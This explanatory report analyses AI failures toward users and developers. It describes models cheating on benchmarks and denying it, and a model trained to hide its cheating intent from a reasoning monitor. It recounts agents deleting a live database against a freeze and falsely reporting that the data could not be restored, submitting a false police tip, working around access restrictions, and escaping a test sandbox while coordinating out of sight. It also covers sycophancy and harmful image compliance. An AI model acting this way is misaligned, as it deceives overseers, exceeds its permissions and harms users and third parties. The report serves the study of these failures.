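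When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating. The models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the files that ran the test. Without the cheated passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent, and some models' official scores were as much as five times their scores without cheating. Cheating can therefore look like competence on any benchmark scored by a program. The Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable because people inspect the finished work.

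Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for the answer. The harshest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. Under Christiano's definition of alignment, a model that looks up an answer because nobody has forbidden it may still be trying to do what its user wants. Much of the original cheating could be of this kind.

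The remaining 8.5 percent is harder to excuse. Eight models still cheated to pass under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

All five frontier models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counts behaviour as cheating only if it goes outside a task's permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The article also reports that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an exception.

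These are better examples of intent failure than a search that nobody had forbidden, because the model had represented the rule and broke it anyway. They are still only evidence of motive, not proof, because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

### When a lower rate misleads

A developer that measures cheating by reading a model's reasoning can lower the measured rate without making the model more honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate.

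Because the training penalised sentences about cheating, a model could avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by writing less about it. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen less cheating than there was. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on what models write in their reasoning.

Measured cheating rates also depend on the detector. AISI used a language model to review each run and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the reviewer may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and shouldn't be read as absolute claims about any model's behavior. By Kouremetis's account, NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while another audit found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's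 own figure for successful runs is about ten times that 3.4 percent. NIST's figure can't fairly be compared with the other two because it is a share of all logs, and the audits also covered different models.

How safe a model looks depends on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a total failure rate of 0.8 percent for the model on one measure, compared with 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In a tougher coding test, where evaluators wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both tests show improvement, but the first result alone could suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

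Most of these tests also involve one agent working alone, which is becoming less typical. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

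The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at. Agents cheated again 70 percent of the time if they had seen a cheating submission accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a team of agents will let its user down.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known early failure of a coding agent happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

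Neither Lemkin nor Replit wanted the deletion, so the agent failed the person instructing it. It is less clear whether this was a failure of competence or intent. The agent could have left the database alone, which points towards intent, but it may have lost track of the freeze or misjudged what its command would do. It later produced an apology saying that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action without any record of what caused it.

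Replit responded by saying it would separate the databases used for development from those used by live applications, which protects customers whatever the agent is trying to do. If agents delete fewer live databases afterwards, the people instructing them are better off, but the models may be no better aligned than before.

Public complaints suggest that smaller versions of the same problem are common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 17.2 percent of them as destructive actions and 43.4 percent as overeagerness, with some reports in both groups. It labelled only 6.0 percent as "reward hacking", so a test of cheating covers a fairly small part of what users complain about.

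The classifier rated the harm negligible or minor in about four fifths of the incidents and severe in 3.4 percent. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't show how many tasks went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### The false police tip

When an AI system fails the person instructing it, the harm sometimes falls mainly on other people. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an automated test that Anthropic was running in July 2026, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a tip form for the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the website contained no description of the killer.

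The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic did not want a false murder tip, so this counts as a failure toward Anthropic under the sorting rule, even though the tip could have harmed the police and the victim's family. Ted's résumé screener is the closest parallel.

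The failure toward Anthropic is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model not to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions did not ban sending ordinary forms. The model had permission to fill in forms and filled one in. It apparently failed to recognise, or gave too little weight to, the difference between a practice form and a message to murder investigators. This looks more like bad judgement than the pursuit of some other goal.

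A multi-principal reading can still explain part of the incident. Anthropic chose to run its experiment on live websites whose owners had not agreed to take part. Even an honest message from the model, marked "test", would have put a useless entry into a murder inquiry's records. If Anthropic would have accepted that, this smaller harm was a conflict failure, because the company wanted the test and the test burdened the police. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, which counts against a charge of a more serious conflict failure.

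The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

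Persistence is hard for the single-principal-first view to explain, because the model may be trying too hard to do what the user asked. When Claude worked around a fee to get data for a researcher, it failed the researcher if they wanted only data it could get properly. But if the researcher would have been pleased to get the data without paying, this was a conflict failure at the expense of whoever charged the fee. Anthropic calls the actions unintended, which favours the first reading, but the same behaviour on behalf of a less scrupulous customer would fit the second.

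More serious incidents had occurred during earlier cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. No principal wanted the break-ins, so here too Claude let down the people instructing it. The incidents are weaker evidence about Claude's intent than the bare facts suggest, because the testers had misinformed it about its situation.

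Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Its first, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

### Engineered down, or changing form?

Defenders of the multi-principal view can reply that companies are fixing these failures for commercial reasons, much as Critch expected. Fortune reports that Anthropic is already changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. In the company's earlier experiments, frontier models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Anthropic later reported on its alignment research blog that newer training has greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in those tests.

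The figures partly support this reply. The cheating rate fell by 71 percent between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The best agent's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell by 40 percent over a longer period. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but they don't suggest that intent failures are continuing at the same rate while competence failures disappear.

Differences between developers suggest that cheating has not fallen as a by-product of greater ability. Some companies' agents cheat in about one run in a hundred and others' in more than half, which is easier to explain if honesty takes separate work. If greater ability alone had reduced cheating, the single-principal-first view would be seriously weakened. Christiano claimed that alignment is a problem distinct from competence, and that claim is consistent with developers reducing cheating by working on it directly.

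The counter-reply is that the failures change form when developers try to suppress them. In Kouremetis's experiment, an instruction not to search the web shifted the cheating towards probing the systems that ran the test. The Anthropic post that reports progress in reducing blackmail also describes four newer failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them. The model that Baker and colleagues trained learned to hide its intention to cheat and kept cheating.

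This evidence varies in strength. Cheating in Kouremetis's tests fell by about three quarters overall, so the new methods of cheating replaced only some of the old ones. Anthropic's newer failures may have turned up only because researchers began looking in new places. The OpenAI result is the strongest of the three because the researchers chose what to penalise and checked the model's cheating separately from its reasoning. But it shows only what happens when written reasoning is penalised, not what happens under every attempt to train a model to be honest.

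Falling rates also don't show how much damage each remaining failure does. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A less capable group of agents might have tried for the same score and failed. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

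## Is a chatbot that flatters its user failing that user or serving its developer?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell people what they want to hear. It can fit either view, since a flattering chatbot may be failing to do what its user really wants or serving its developer's business at the user's expense. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025.

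### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

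Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' doubts. It went with the users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and started a full rollback on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

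The New York Times later reported details that OpenAI had left out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

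The rollback didn't end the flattery either. It restored a March version called GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Protest and withdrawal

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and immediately cut off access to the old model. Platformer reported a large backlash, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work over and preferred the old model's warmth.

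By October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number may be several times higher. Some GPT-4o users protested again, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. Software developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027.

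### Three readings of the flattery

Suppose a user skipped their brother's wedding over an unpaid loan and asks ChatGPT whether that was right. ChatGPT answers yes, and the user stops answering the brother's calls.

| Reading | What went wrong | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured approval (single principal) | Training rewarded answers the user liked instead of answers that helped | The developer wanted candid answers and removes flattery even when this costs it visits |
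| Engagement (two principals) | Flattery brought the user back, as the developer wanted | The developer knew that flattery hurt users and kept it because it increased use |
| Third party | The answer harmed the brother | The user, after hearing the brother's side, would still want the same answer |

OpenAI's posts support the mismeasured-approval reading. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew HH within days. But the posts are a company's account of its own mistake, and a company that cared only about use would probably also have withdrawn HH quickly, because the public was mocking it. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", for example, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

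Even if this reading is right, it's unclear what kind of failure occurred. The model may have learned to pursue approval instead of the user's interest, which is an intent failure, or it may have mistaken praise for help, which is closer to the error of Christiano's shopper, who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

The engagement reading depends on what OpenAI wanted from return visits. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came for. It also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are fair evidence of usefulness when people use a chatbot to fix spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence when they consult it about their families, since they may come back for the praise.

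Approval and return visits also seem to have mattered at different stages. OpenAI says thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward that trained the model. Return visits came in later, when the company compared finished candidates and chose one to release. Both readings could therefore be partly true. Training on approval may have made the model flatter users, and a preference for return visits may have helped get that model chosen for release.

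Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that when people come to rely on an assistant, its developer owes them duties like a trustee's, including loyalty. On this view, a developer that lets engagement or satisfaction metrics shape such an assistant can have a conflict of loyalty even if no user is harmed. That makes the engagement reading easier to establish as an ethical complaint, because nobody has to prove exploitation. The argument adds less to an explanation of the April update, because a developer with a conflict of loyalty can still make an honest mistake, just as a doctor with shares in a drug company can write a bad prescription by mistake.

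The August protest fits neither reading well. Many of the people who asked for GPT-4o back had used it for months and knew how it behaved. If they still wanted its warmth on reflection, the model wasn't obviously failing them by supplying it, and OpenAI wasn't obviously exploiting them by restoring the model. The loudest complaints had shifted from too much flattery in April to too little in August. Letting users choose a personality can settle most of that disagreement, but it does not protect someone whose delusions the chatbot confirms. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

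### How often models take the user's side

The wedding example resembles the disputes that researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon used to study sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. A second set contained 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the conduct in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear side, but the median model took a clear side on only 1,432 statements,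 so outright endorsement was much less common across the full set.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares participants whose conduct was endorsed with those whose conduct was criticised.

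| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they were also 13 percent more inclined to come back with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence.

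These results explain why the GPT-4o episode is hard to interpret. Flattery raises both users' approval and their wish to return, so a developer that sincerely used ratings to measure helpfulness could release the same model as one that only wanted visits. Telling these developers apart would require a behaviour that users dislike but that brings them back, or one that they rate highly and that lets them leave satisfied. The tone team's complaint that HH was too eager to keep talking only hints at the first kind of behaviour.

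The experiments also provide the best evidence for the third-party reading. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement.

This still doesn't show a conflict failure. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended and wrote, and didn't follow up with the people on the other side. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. Most importantly, the user and the brother may want the same thing. If the user would rather have stayed close to the brother than won the argument, the chatbot failed the user too, and serving the user properly would have helped both. The multi-principal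 view clearly fits only a user who, on reflection, wanted the endorsement at the brother's expense.

### Size and resistance to pressure

If sycophancy came mainly from a lack of ability, larger models should show less of it. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using 19 open-weight models with 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models to choose the confidence rating, from low to very high, that experts had given each of 770 claims in official US climate assessments. In some runs, the user insisted on a wrong rating.

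Resistance to user pressure did not rise steadily with model size. When the user cited unnamed researchers and the model saw only the claim, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family scored 54.2 percent, the same as without pressure. The 1-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models scored zero, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 26.9 percent. Supporting evidence didn't reliably help. When Koneru and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter model a description of the evidence and the remaining research gaps, its score under pressure fell to 11.7 percent, but it rose to 47.3 percent when they added the experts' reasons for their rating.

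The smallest model's score probably doesn't reflect firmness, because experts had rated 53.9 percent of the claims "high" and a model that always answered "high" would score almost the same. Without that model, the Gemma results look more like an ordinary improvement with size, starting from zero. The user's messages also ended with a request to rate the claim accordingly, so some models may have been following that instruction rather than flattering the user. The largest of these models is far smaller than the systems behind ChatGPT.

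The move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is better but less precise evidence about those systems. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. GPT-5 was more capable, but OpenAI had also made it less validating, so the comparison doesn't show that capability reduces flattery. As with cheating, what the developer trains for seems to matter more than capability. Cheng and colleagues measured models of GPT-4o's generation, so their rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

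### What would change the verdict

The April update gives little reason to favor one view over the other. Both predict that a model trained on users' approval will flatter them, and both can explain why OpenAI released the update and then withdrew it.

OpenAI's conduct over the following months slightly favours the multi-principal view. Mark's recommendation model stopped being a failure toward him once he knew about the polarisation and carried on. Similarly, OpenAI knew from late April that GG was sycophantic but left it as the default. In October, when a safer chatbot proved less popular, OpenAI set a growth target. Technical difficulty is also a poor excuse for missing the problem, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 seems fair for this later conduct, which would move even odds to 60:40.

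Even 1.5 may be too high. OpenAI said it kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding, which users wanted too. Critch's argument also predicts that companies will look after their own customers and neglect everyone else. ChatGPT's users are OpenAI's customers, so harm to the brother would fit his argument better than harm to the user does.

Internal documents could move the ratio much further. It would rise sharply if OpenAI had evidence in May 2025 that GG was hurting people and kept GG in use to protect its daily user numbers. It would fall if records showed that managers had rejected a version because it flattered users, even though it brought them back more often. The October memo alone can't settle the question, because a company can pursue 5 percent growth by making its product more useful. The memo would matter more if staff had proposed restoring the flattery to meet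 the growth target, or if a limit on sycophancy had taken priority over that target.

Some of these records may reach investigators before any court hears the lawsuits over chatbot harm. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, demanding records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Investigators could start with the test results for HH, which should show how much more often its users came back and what OpenAI's staff thought of the difference at the time.

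## Does harm that users do to other people with AI shrink as models improve?

When someone asks an AI tool to undress a photograph of a stranger, the user clearly wants something the stranger does not, so a tool that makes the picture serves the user at the stranger's expense. By contrast, when a chatbot flatters its user, it is hard to tell whether the user and the brother really want different things.

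A more capable model may recognise and refuse more harmful requests, but it can also do more damage when it complies. The two effects multiply:

harm per harmful request = chance that the model complies × damage when it does

Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how much damage results each time it does. Total harm can therefore rise even when a new model refuses more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old model complies with 40 percent of harmful requests, causing one unit of damage each time, and its successor complies with 10 percent, causing five units each time. The harm from 100 such requests rises from 40 units to 50.

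With faked images, the second effect comes mostly from the drop in the effort needed to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of the forum 4chan, points out that newer image models can depict a particular person from as few as 20 photographs, so users can fake images of ordinary people as well as film stars. By the end of 2025, they could do it with one photograph and a short sentence.

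### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photograph on X, tag Grok's account and ask for a change to the picture, and Grok posts the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that from late December 2025 users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

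The person making the request was rarely the person who had posted the photograph. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) sampled 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. In 97.5 percent of the replies, someone other than the original author had called on Grok, although this figure covers requests of every kind. Some teenagers had asked for harmless pictures of themselves, for example as a ballerina, and strangers then asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied in every such example that Bouchaud gives.

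Estimates of the scale vary widely. The highest comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group. Conger and colleagues report its figures alongside their own. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives an hourly count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) applies the strictest definition and reports the lowest share.

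| Source | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million in eleven days |
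| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg Law | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | About 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image | The user explicitly asked for a non-consensual intimate image and got one | About 3% |

Different definitions explain much of the spread in the estimates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center ignored the prompts, so its total includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures that Grok generated from text alone. The Center extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 images of children from 101 in its sample, which implies a sampling error of about 20% in either direction.

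The count also depends heavily on how much people use the model. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, about 14 times as many. There is no sign that the model improved in between. Musk had advertised what it could do, and far more people tried it.

### What xAI and regulators did

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later X said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the change reportedly did not cover the Grok Assistant on X, and people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures the next morning. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards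 and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

Nine reporters tested Grok's new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to Malwarebytes' summary, Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the picture. Five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance.

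According to a defence of Grok quoted by Taylor Wessing, it refuses to produce anything illegal, but "adversarial hacking" of prompts may occasionally produce something unexpected. If so, Grok failed its developer as well as the people in the photographs. The Reuters test doesn't settle whether the defence is true, because the reporters didn't ask for nudity and some of the pictures may have been lawful. But Bouchaud's examples are hard to reconcile with it, because strangers got sexualised pictures of teenagers by asking in plain words.

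Governments reacted within days. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia blocked Grok and that India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and governance. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

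Decisions took much longer. In February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which left X as the target. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission was still investigating in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had by then produced three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok.

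### The same requests to other chatbots

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The Independent reports that all three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about non-consensual content.

A refusal is evidence of a different policy only if the model could have made the picture. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, describes a WIRED investigation which found that people had used both Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, and that Reddit users were swapping techniques for doing it with Gemini. Both tools' safeguards sometimes failed, but both could make the pictures, so inability doesn't explain their refusals. There is no similar evidence for Llama.

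Ability therefore can't explain why Grok complied with most of the Reuters prompts while Gemini and ChatGPT complied with none. The most likely cause is what each developer trained or set its system to refuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. The Reuters test can't establish that motive, but it shows that other companies chose differently.

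Grok and ChatGPT differed in how they delivered pictures as well as in how often they refused. Grok posted its pictures on a social network, often under the victim's own post, while ChatGPT gives a picture to the person who asked for it. This was also a product decision. Nobody has published a comparable count of images from the private chatbots, so the comparison covers how often the systems complied with the same prompts, not the total harm each caused.

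Even the stricter systems recognise harm rather crudely. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image editors with safe and unsafe pictures and several kinds of instruction. When the instruction showed harmful intent, the share of edits allowed fell sharply, to about 13 percent for Gemini and 18 percent for GPT, whether or not the picture was safe. Alibaba's Qwen showed no such sharp drop. GPT always refused one harmful instruction but allowed another a third of the time, although a text filter scored them as equally risky. The refused instruction contained the word "inappropriate", so GPT may have been reacting to that word.

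Much of the abuse on X was done through small edits. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that the harm often came from the combination of the photograph, the requested change and the result. A model that judged all three together could refuse more of the harmful edits and fewer of the innocent ones, so better models could reduce this harm if their developers want them to.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

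Cyberattacks are a better test of whether capable models do more damage, because breaking into a computer takes more skill than editing a photograph. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

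The jump appears larger in Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the total doesn't count those separately.

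Some of the rise may also be part of an older trend. Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the number of nationally significant attacks in Britain had already doubled in the year hackers hit Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer.

These figures don't include the number of attempts, so they can't show whether each use of AI does more harm than before. The NCSC's description suggests growth in the number of attacks, since people will launch more if each one takes less effort. An hour of an attacker's work may now do much more damage than a year ago, even though a well-defended company faces much the same techniques.

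The NCSC also said that the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further to remove its refusals, and the developer can't cut off access. With resold access, the developer still runs the model and can refuse requests or cut the customer off. The rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether the best closed models are getting better at refusing. But open models trail the best closed models by months, so a closed model's refusal may only delay an attacker who is willing to wait.

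### Teams of agents and the people outside them

In both the Grok and the cyberattack cases, the user wanted something harmful. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious case, in which a client asks only for a business result but pursuing it may harm other people. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model.

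Ten of the tasks were to write a consultant's proposal. Shen and colleagues based these on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, such as a lender that had discriminated against borrowers. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

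Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For proposals, the ethics score measured adherence to Anthropic's published standards for Claude on a seven-point scale, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical.

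The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split up the work, so an agent projecting revenue considered only revenue. When some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The tasks do set business goals against outsiders, since what benefits the client harms borrowers, patients and readers. It is less clear that the results are conflict failures. A hospital that asks for lower costs presumably doesn't want to miss cases of sepsis, so a program that misses them has failed the hospital as well as the patients. A proposal that breaks Anthropic's standards has also failed Anthropic. Agents that lose track of a constraint when they divide up a job are coordinating poorly, which is closer to a competence failure than to obedience that harms someone else.

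In a variant of the experiment, Shen and colleagues tested conflict more directly by telling the agents to ignore ethics, which made the client's priorities explicit. Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than when they had faced only a trade-off, and in the sepsis task they consistently refused to discharge patients when doing so would be life-threatening. Teams were more willing to put the business goal first. The agents apparently recognised an openly harmful instruction more easily than a harmful side effect, but this advantage was weaker when several agents shared the work.

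Shen and colleagues also repeated the original tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Their regression gives the following changes for teams, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Task | Change in teams' ethics score | Change in teams' business score | Ethics gap between single agents and teams, old model → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.50 | −0.58 | 0.48 → 0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.21 | −0.14 | 0.14 → 0.14 |
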